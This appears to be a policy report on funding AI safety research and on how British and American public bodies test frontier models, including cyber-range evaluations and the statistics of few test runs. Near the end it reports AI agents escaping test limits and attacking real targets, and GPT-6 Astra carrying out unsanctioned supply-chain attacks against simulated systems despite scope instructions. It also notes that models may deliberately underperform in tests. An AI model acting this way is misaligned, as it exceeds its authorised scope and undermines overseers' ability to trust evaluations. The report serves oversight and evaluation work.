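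A project need not pass all four tests. Basic alignment research may come too late for the next model and still be worth funding, because the problem will remain. A funder that cared only about speed and immediate use would fund only model evaluations, and would learn which models were dangerous but not how to make them safer.

### When safety research mostly measures capability

Critics argue that much of what researchers call safety progress would have happened anyway as models became more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim on safety benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to measure safety.

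They first gave 26 chat models a single capability score. They put the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a table, *B*, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. They then found the weighting of the columns that best separated the models, called the first principal component, or PC1. The capability score of model *i* is

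score(*i*) = (*B* · PC1)(*i*)

which is a weighted sum of that model's results. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

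| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the three benchmarks at the top of the table are almost capability tests themselves. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A government that paid researchers to raise those scores might be paying for an improvement that the next, larger model would bring anyway.

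Part of the problem is how researchers calculate the score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

Later studies of agents show a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how likely models are to take dangerous actions, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most likely to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly capable and much safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than general progress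 would predict.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but their accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16.

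Another flaw in R-Judge's headline score, F1, is that it gives credit for answering "unsafe" every time. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that does this scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). On R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models that gave valid answers.

A benchmark can also make a weak model look safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 percent of the safe records as safe, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so the small model may have scored well partly because it wasn't capable of completing the tasks.

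The criticism is therefore right about many measures but doesn't apply to safety research as a whole. Research can be useful even if its benchmarks also track capability. For example, Ren and colleagues criticise research on overseeing models smarter than their supervisors, because its benchmarks are hard science questions that more capable models answer better. But that research is meant to help a weaker supervisor judge a stronger model's answers, and the correlation between benchmark scores and capability is weak evidence about whether a method does that.

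Funders can protect themselves with fairly little effort by asking applicants to report how their measure correlates with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and to show an improvement while keeping the underlying model the same. They should also insist on a large sample of models. Wang and colleagues first saw a strong trade-off between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

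### Whether safer technology makes companies race harder

Safety research might also succeed without making the world safer, because people take more risks when they feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory car safety features by driving more dangerously. Cohen and Einav (2003) later found that seat belt laws did save lives, with no clear sign of more dangerous driving.

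AI companies in a race have a stronger motive than drivers to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, the danger grew with the number of teams and with how much they knew about one another's capabilities. The second finding is a reason to be careful about publishing detailed test results.

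A simple model with invented numbers shows how a safety gain can vanish. Two companies choose speeds *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first wins a prize with probability *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize, is

e^(−*k*(*x*₁ + *x*₂))

where *k* is the danger per unit of speed. Going faster makes a company more likely to win, but less likely to have anything to win. If each company chooses the best speed given what the other does, both choose 1/(2*k*).

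Suppose *k* is 0.1, so that each company's speed is 5 and the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent. If publicly funded research then halves *k* to 0.05, both companies double their speed to 10. AI arrives sooner, but the probability of catastrophe is still 63 percent.

When a company's only choice is whether to launch a system, safety research can increase the actual risk. A company that sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe may decide not to launch. If research lowers the chance to 8 percent, the company may go ahead, and the actual risk rises from zero to 8 percent.

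These results hold only if the companies believe the technology has become safer, are able to go faster, and had been holding back because of the danger. If chips or electricity limited each company's speed to 6, the same research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 63 to 45 percent. A legal speed limit of 5 would lower it to 39 percent. In Gan's model of a race, the companies were already refusing to slow down, and extra safety research did reduce the risk.

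Different research can have the opposite effect. Suppose both companies believe that *k* is 0.05 when it is really 0.1. They will choose a speed of 10, and the true probability of catastrophe will be 86 percent. A convincing test that corrected their mistake would make them slow down, reducing the probability to 63 percent.

Nobody knows how strongly real AI companies would respond to a safety gain, so the objection is hard to dismiss. It is a good reason to pair safety research with limits on speed, and to fund the testing and verification that would make those limits workable. But limits without better methods would leave *k* as high as before, so the objection is a weak reason to stop the research.

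### Grants and in-house research

Kraprayoon would match the form of funding to the maturity of the technology, with quick, small grants for basic research and larger commitments for work with clear technical milestones.

Open grants can reach people a government could never hire. AISI's Alignment Project, which accepts applications from researchers outside Britain, has divided over £27 million among about 60 projects, an average of around £450,000 each. Its main achievement so far is bringing together the money and the researchers. It made its first awards in early 2026, so few projects have had time to produce a method that testers can use.

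Grants are often too slow for this field. A representative of an American charity told the Paris Peace Forum that getting from a call for proposals to payment takes about five months at best. Expert review is also less reliable than it looks, because two reviewers' detailed assessments of the same proposal agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. The Volkswagen Foundation has drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality threshold, so reviewers don't have to argue over small differences they can't judge.

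Smaller grants can be awarded faster. Kraprayoon cites a programme of small exploratory grants at America's National Science Foundation, in which more than 10 percent of projects led to transformative results. That may be a good return when the grants are cheap, but a funder has to be willing to defend the many projects that produce ordinary results.

Funding research quickly does little good if the money then stops. A fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to replace it.

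A government can instead employ researchers itself. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and Wang and colleagues used it to run AgentHarm. In-house researchers can build exactly what the government's testers need and can work with secret material. But they are hard to hire, and outsiders find it harder to spot mistakes in secret work. Most governments will therefore want to fund some outside research too.

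### Technical programmes, prizes and promises to buy

In a goal-driven programme, a manager chooses a technical target, pays several teams to work towards it, and can move money away from approaches that fail. The American defence research agency DARPA made this model famous, and Britain copied parts of it in its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to produce mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Researchers would describe the system's surroundings in a mathematical model, state which outcomes are acceptable, and let the AI act only when a checker confirms that its plan meets those requirements. This is plausible for a well-understood system such as an electricity grid. It is much harder for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can fully model what its users might do. No such guarantee yet exists for a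 frontier model in general use.

Around 2020, DARPA began a similarly ambitious programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which sought defences that would work against many kinds of misleading input. The programme left researchers with useful free tools for testing defences, but attackers can still get around the safeguards of leading models. A goal-driven programme can be worthwhile even if it misses its target, provided the funder plans for useful products along the way.

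With a prize, the funder pays only for success. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4 million, and the finalists released their systems for anyone to use.

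That contest worked partly because the organisers could check whether a repair had fixed the flaw. A prize for "solving alignment" would have no such test, and teams might win it by exploiting weaknesses in the judging. Prizes suit verification better, because organisers can invite attackers to try to cheat a device. The Institute for Progress proposes prizes of this kind, funded by charities and led by CAISI.

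In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes it to a set standard. Donors pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries this way, which removed much of the manufacturers' fear that nobody would pay for the doses. More than 150 million children have since received the vaccines.

In AI, Kraprayoon suggests using the method for products with clear technical requirements, such as secure computing clusters for training large models. For example, a government might promise to buy 1,000 secure servers at a fixed price if they withstand six months of attacks by its own experts. The method wouldn't suit basic interpretability research, because officials can't specify in advance what researchers should discover.

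### Computing power and company money

Grants of computing power can change the results of research as well as its speed. The Paris Peace Forum notes that a model's measured abilities keep rising as testers use more computing power, so a poorly equipped laboratory may report that a model is safer than it is. America's National AI Research Resource is oversubscribed, so safety research would need a reserved share of its computing time, with conditions that stop recipients from using it mainly to build more capable models.

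Some research also needs access to the models, which outside researchers mostly get through arrangements that a developer can withdraw at any time. An outside group that publishes an embarrassing finding about a model risks losing the access it needs for future research.

Company money creates the same problem. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several charitable donors in starting the AI Safety Fund, with initial commitments of more than $10 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. Such money can influence research even if no company interferes. An applicant who knows where the money comes from may propose a project on how models work in general, without examining whether a donor's latest product is safe.

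Governments can accept companies' money and still reduce their influence over the research. Companies could pay into a common fund for several years at a time, with no say over which projects receive grants or what researchers publish. The funding contract could also guarantee researchers access to the donor's models until each project ends. Governments should use their own budgets to pay for work that directly evaluates a donor's products, so that the evaluators' salaries don't depend on that company.

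## Building a public body that can test frontier models

Government evaluators need an organisation that can access the models and report findings to people with the power to act on them. Britain and the United States founded theirs three years ago, but neither organisation can compel companies to do anything. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and publishes often, while the American centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

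### What the body needs

AISI adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay so that it can compete with companies for specialists without raising other civil servants' pay. According to its job advert *Cyber Security researcher*, a level 3 post pays £65,000 to £75,000, about half of which is the allowance. The top level pays £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance.

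At $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, almost the same as the normal ceiling on US federal pay. Salaries alone therefore don't explain why AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, although that salary is more competitive in London than in San Francisco.

Security vetting also shrinks the pool of candidates. AISI's advert for a *Research Scientist - Strategic Awareness* asks for a security clearance, which requires at least two years' residence in Britain. That rules out many foreign researchers in a field that recruits worldwide. A testing body can borrow staff from other agencies, but the Institute for Progress considers this a stopgap.

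When a company hosts its own model, testers send it tasks over the internet and the company's chips do most of the computing. But testers need their own chips to run open-weight models and to handle material they can't send to a company. AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, including the AI Research Resource. In 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the resource's Isambard-AI supercomputer as one of the most powerful in Europe for AI.

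Testers may need questions with classified answers, and computers that no outsider can reach, to find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged American centre with its own high-security computing. It would cost $155 to $275 million to set up and $67 to $155 million a year to run. Even the lower set-up figure is more than 15 times what Congress gave the centre for 2026.

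How much testers learn also depends on the terms of access. Suppose a developer lends them a finished product for five days. The safeguards block most dangerous requests, so the testers learn how well the safeguards work but little about what a thief could do with stolen weights. With five weeks and a second version without safeguards, they could measure both, and the developer would have time to fix what they found.

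Testing just before release can be too late. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister about the incident in their letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). To examine systems earlier, a public body needs access during *internal deployment*, when a developer uses a model inside the company.

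The other requirements cost little but depend on politicians. A law that creates the body and lists its tasks makes it harder for a new minister to close it or change its purpose. The body also needs a senior official who will read its findings before making a decision, and the freedom to publish them so that others can check them. The Associated Press compares this to car safety, where American officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set standards.

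AI testers will sometimes have to delay publication, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But if a minister or the tested company can block a report permanently, the public can't tell whether a model passed or the government hid a bad result.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name and a narrower remit in February 2025. The UK government announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, leave aside bias and freedom of speech, and work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

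The AI Security Institute says it is designed like a start-up within government, and it has hired its leaders from both government and the tech industry. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. These hires give the institute good contacts in companies and the security services, but they also mean that some of the people who test models have worked for the companies that make them, and may hope to work there again.

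AISI gets access to the models it tests through voluntary agreements. By February 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. It also gets a privileged view of how companies develop their models. Companies have a reason to cooperate because AISI's testers find faults that the companies would rather fix before release. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister credited the testers with finding many vulnerabilities.

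The institute publishes its research agenda, its technical papers and a regular survey of trends in frontier AI. Other governments and universities can repeat its methods with Inspect and the institute's other free testing tools.

AISI has no statutory powers, so it can't demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. This is deliberate policy. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role is to build evidence and inform decisions. Under that approach, a health regulator would deal with a medical chatbot, but no regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before someone uses it for a particular purpose.

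In May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, she told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that a number of those instances were already illegal. Dodds's example is better evidence about AISI's powers than about its tests, because even an accurate warning would have left the decision with xAI.

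### The American centre

The American centre opened inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with AISI.

The Trump administration kept the institute but has renamed it twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that his department called it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. The second change, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, probably means less than the first. President Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence", and by 30 September NIST had also titled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*.

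Other decisions in 2026 did more damage. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Transformer reports that it did so partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted without explanation the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

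The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official described the appointment as temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the director of NIST was still filling in.

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still evaluating frontier models. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But the centre had little influence. It seems to have run its tests only days before the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over that decision, and Transformer found little sign that the test results affected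 it.

### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so little is known about how the arrangement works.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. They have some grounds, since the same administration had already removed a director and stopped the reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues more broadly that officials are treating model safety as a national security matter, which allows more secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

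Other people see this as a promotion. In the Commerce Department, the centre had a small budget and nobody had to listen to it. Closer contact with the president's staff might get its warnings heard in time and bring it more money. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. If that group makes the decisions about models, a testing centre without direct contact with the White House will have little effect.

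Both readings could be correct, because a body can lose independence and gain influence at the same time. AISI is now in the prime minister's office and still publishes, so being close to the head of government does not necessarily stop a testing body from publishing. The Institute for Progress had recommended giving the American centre a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, but as part of a plan that would also give it more money and autonomy.

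The reported arrangement has neither safeguard. It is informal, so the White House can give the centre instructions, or stop listening to it, without leaving a public record. The acting director also has another agency to run. If the centre gets a permanent director with technical experience and starts publishing again, the optimistic reading will become more plausible. If it only gives private briefings, nobody outside government will be able to tell whether the White House acted on them.

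### Giving the centre a legal basis

No statute sets out the centre's duties, which helps explain how the administration could change so much so quickly. H.R. 9363, a House bill, would write the centre into law, which would make it harder to close. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill would limit the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it because the right number was not yet clear. Like the cap on federal pay, such a limit could stop the centre from fully using a bigger budget.

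The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that four U.S. senators introduced in February, would make it the centre's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. Among many other tasks, the centre would assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". That part of the bill would therefore not require a company to share an unreleased model.

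The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise the centre, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. A statute would help, but it can't make a president appoint a good director, and it won't guarantee that the centre publishes its findings unless Congress explicitly requires it to.

Lawmakers are also discussing which department should house the centre. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a finding that a profitable model is dangerous. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Institute for Progress would leave it in Commerce, near the offices that deal with semiconductors and export controls. H.R. 9363 would postpone the choice by ordering a study.

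### What $84 million would buy

IFP listed the tasks that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary gave the centre, and estimated how many staff each would need. IFP's full plan would employ 184 people and cost $84 million a year, or about $456,000 per person.

The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200 for everyone. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which is close to NIST's own ratio, and adds a 10 percent buffer for further overheads. On top of that subtotal, it adds 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing:

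$195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000

| Item | Per head | For 184 staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $195,200 | $35.9 million | 43% |
| Other employment costs | $156,200 | $28.7 million | 34% |
| Buffer for further overheads | $35,100 | $6.5 million | 8% |
| Contracts and grants | $38,600 | $7.1 million | 8% |
| Computing | $30,900 | $5.7 million | 7% |
| Total | $456,000 | $83.9 million | 100% |

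IFP's costs for each group of tasks imply that about 70 people would develop tests and standards, and 39 would run tests and monitor the field. Another 29 would work with industry, other agencies and foreign partners, and 10 would bring outside expertise into government. That leaves 36 for leadership and support.

Almost twice as many people would develop tests as run them. IFP expects this to change once the first tests are ready, because it believes they can last many years without major updates. That seems optimistic, given how quickly models have learned to complete longer cyber tasks. The centre may have to keep most of those 70 people writing new tests.

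The flat salary is a simplification too. IFP acknowledges that it overstates the pay of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

The computing budget is probably the weakest part of the plan, because IFP set it as a share of staff costs and did not base it on the number of tests. If the centre ran 30 tests a year, the $5.7 million budget would provide $190,000 for each. If each test needed $1 million of computing, it would cover only five. The calculation also has no separate item for building a secure facility, which is a large part of the Federation of American Scientists' proposal.

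IFP also priced a smaller version at $26 million a year, which would pay for about 57 people at the same cost per head. These staff could run basic tests for weapons and cyber dangers on new American and foreign models, but would have little time to work with industry or the intelligence agencies.

### Who should do the testing

A government doesn't have to employ every tester itself. Government testers, like in-house researchers, can handle secret material but are hard to hire. Politicians can also stop them from publishing, as happened in Washington.

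Private evaluators can pay market salaries and expand quickly when several companies release models in the same month. Their independence depends largely on who hires them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those firms' access or drop them. A government contract removes the evaluators' financial reason to please the company they are testing, unless they hope to sell that company their services later.

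A more permanent option is a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation outside the civil service that works for a government department under a long-term contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, arguing that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires. The department would still need some experts of its own to decide what the laboratory should test and judge the results.

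Licensing private auditors could expand testing without a matching increase in government staff. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would have the centre license these auditors and require frontier companies to use one. This suits routine checks at many companies. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, they may prefer lenient ones, as in financial auditing. The draft also wouldn't require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations. The centre would still need enough testers to repeat some of the audits, so that it could identify careless auditors.

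Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that an outside test would miss, such as which unreleased models the staff already use and how managers react to warnings. For this reason, the Institute for Progress recommends placing the centre's employees in frontier companies. The main risk is that they come to share the host company's view of what is safe, or start hoping for a job at that company. A government could reduce that risk by moving them to another company every six months and having the centre, not the company, decide their promotions.

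Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that the role of government testers becomes unclear if officials also encourage companies to set up internal evaluations or hire outside evaluators. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to work with independent auditors. Public testers would still be useful for secret work, surprise checks of private audits, and cases where a company disputes a result.

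The best mix depends on the country. A country with no frontier companies could keep a small expert team and buy most of its tests. The United States has more reason to place people inside companies, because many of the leading developers are based in the country and their riskiest work may happen before release.

### How these bodies fail

Outsiders rarely see how a testing body works, but some failures leave visible signs. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

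| Failure | Visible sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies refuse access or grant it late | Reports cover only models already on sale | Testers needed longer to check a result |
| Officials withhold results | Publication stops, or agreements vanish from a website | A serious flaw is not yet fixed |
| Specialists leave for industry | Long vacancies, and former testers working at AI companies | Fixed-term posts came to an end |
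| Testers depend on a company's goodwill | They never criticise a company that gives them access | The company fixed the faults first |

Developers' own documents are a useful check. Companies usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing its abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, but none from the American centre. The American testers may have reported faults privately, but a long run of cards without their findings would suggest that they were getting too little access or finding too little.

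Dependence on goodwill is the hardest failure to detect because it can look like a good working relationship. Testers who fear losing access may soften a harsh report without being asked, and readers will see only the softened version.

A legislature can question testers in private about access and pressure, but only if they attend. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away.

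A public register of access would help without revealing any flaws in the models. For each major model, the testing body could publish the dates it requested and received access, the version it tested and whether it finished testing. If a company gave testers five weeks with one model and two days with the next, anyone could see the change and ask why.

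## Turning test results into evidence for a decision

A public body can have full access to a model and still give a minister poor evidence about it. Evaluators have to choose the question, build tasks that help answer it, get the model to perform as well as it can, score the runs, compare the score with a threshold and report what the result implies. Even an accurate score is of little use if the tasks measured something other than what the minister wanted to know.

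### One test from start to finish

In 2026 AISI built Zero Energy to test whether a model could break into a well-protected company network on its own. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for models to attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that AISI had moved from single hacking puzzles to ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and mostly left out the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody planted a way into Zero Energy.

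AISI spent five months on the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The model had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research computers, starting with a network connection but no password.

The next step is *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave the models plenty of time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

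GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Officials then need something to compare the score with. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI wrote that threshold and can change it. The comparison therefore helps officials judge whether OpenAI is applying its own policy, but they still have to decide how much risk the country should accept.

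The NCSC provided the written judgement. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. But he warned that the result did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

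Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws within hours and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI had also shared the findings with the prime minister before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks. OpenAI replied that the released model had stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that customers need extra vetting for wider access.

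A setup error can easily change what a test measures. AISI meant the models to start outside the company's internal network, but it misconfigured a router, so they could reach protected systems from the start. The test therefore measured what the models could do after getting a foothold, and it provides little evidence about whether they could have got one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

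### Showing that a model can, cannot or will not

If a model breaks into a network and the testers confirm that it didn't cheat, they know it can break into that kind of network. They learn much less if it fails, because the model may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens, got stuck on something irrelevant or deliberately underperformed.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

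AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In April, Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way. An official who had taken this failure to mean that the model could not carry out such attacks would have been wrong within weeks. By May, a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

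Better elicitation can turn a model's failure into a success without changing the model. When AISI capped GPT-5.5 at 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of the six longest puzzles in AISI's collection on every attempt. Without the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. To report a failure honestly, testers therefore have to state the token budget, the tools the model had and how hard they tried to get it to succeed.

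Whether a model will misbehave is a separate question from whether it can, and it needs different evidence. Knowing that a locksmith can open your front door doesn't tell you whether he will. To learn what a model tends to do, testers put it in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The result depends on the situations they choose, so they can't simply look for the model's best performance.

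### What a handful of runs can tell

Each run of a cyber range costs money and hours, so testers usually do few of them. Suppose a model has a true success rate *p* and every run is independent. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*)

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which by the usual 95 percent standard is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were below that range, three or more successes would occur less than one time in 40, and if it were above, three or fewer would be equally rare.

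The later version's 6 successes in 10 runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first range. If both versions had the same true rate of 45 percent, a gap of at least three successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved. With only ten runs, even a single run matters. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 2 in 10, while AISI's later post gives 3 in 10.

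This uncertainty matters less for some decisions than for others. An attacker can try again, so even if the true success rate were only 7 percent, 30 attempts would give an 89 percent chance of at least one success, provided the victim didn't notice the earlier attempts. Three successes were enough for AISI to urge organisations to get their basic security right, but too few to show how much better one model was than another, which a regulator might need to know before restricting only one of them.

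Test results that show no failures are harder to use. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 100 runs. If it misbehaved 3 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.97^100, or just under 5 percent, so a rate near 3 percent remains possible. At that rate, a million real uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs. A typical Zero Energy run costs $168, so testing one model in one scenario would cost about $5 million. Those runs still wouldn't cover situations the testers hadn't thought of, because repeating a scenario mostly produces the same evidence again.

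### GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks

During the summer of 2026, several companies' AI agents attacked real, out-of-bounds targets while taking cyber tests. AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same, so it ran similar tests with simulated targets before the model's release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which AISI published in September 2026, reports that other language models played the computers and people GPT-6 Astra dealt with, and that no action reached the real world. AISI switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

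A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim will later install. GPT-6 Astra completed one without authorisation in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

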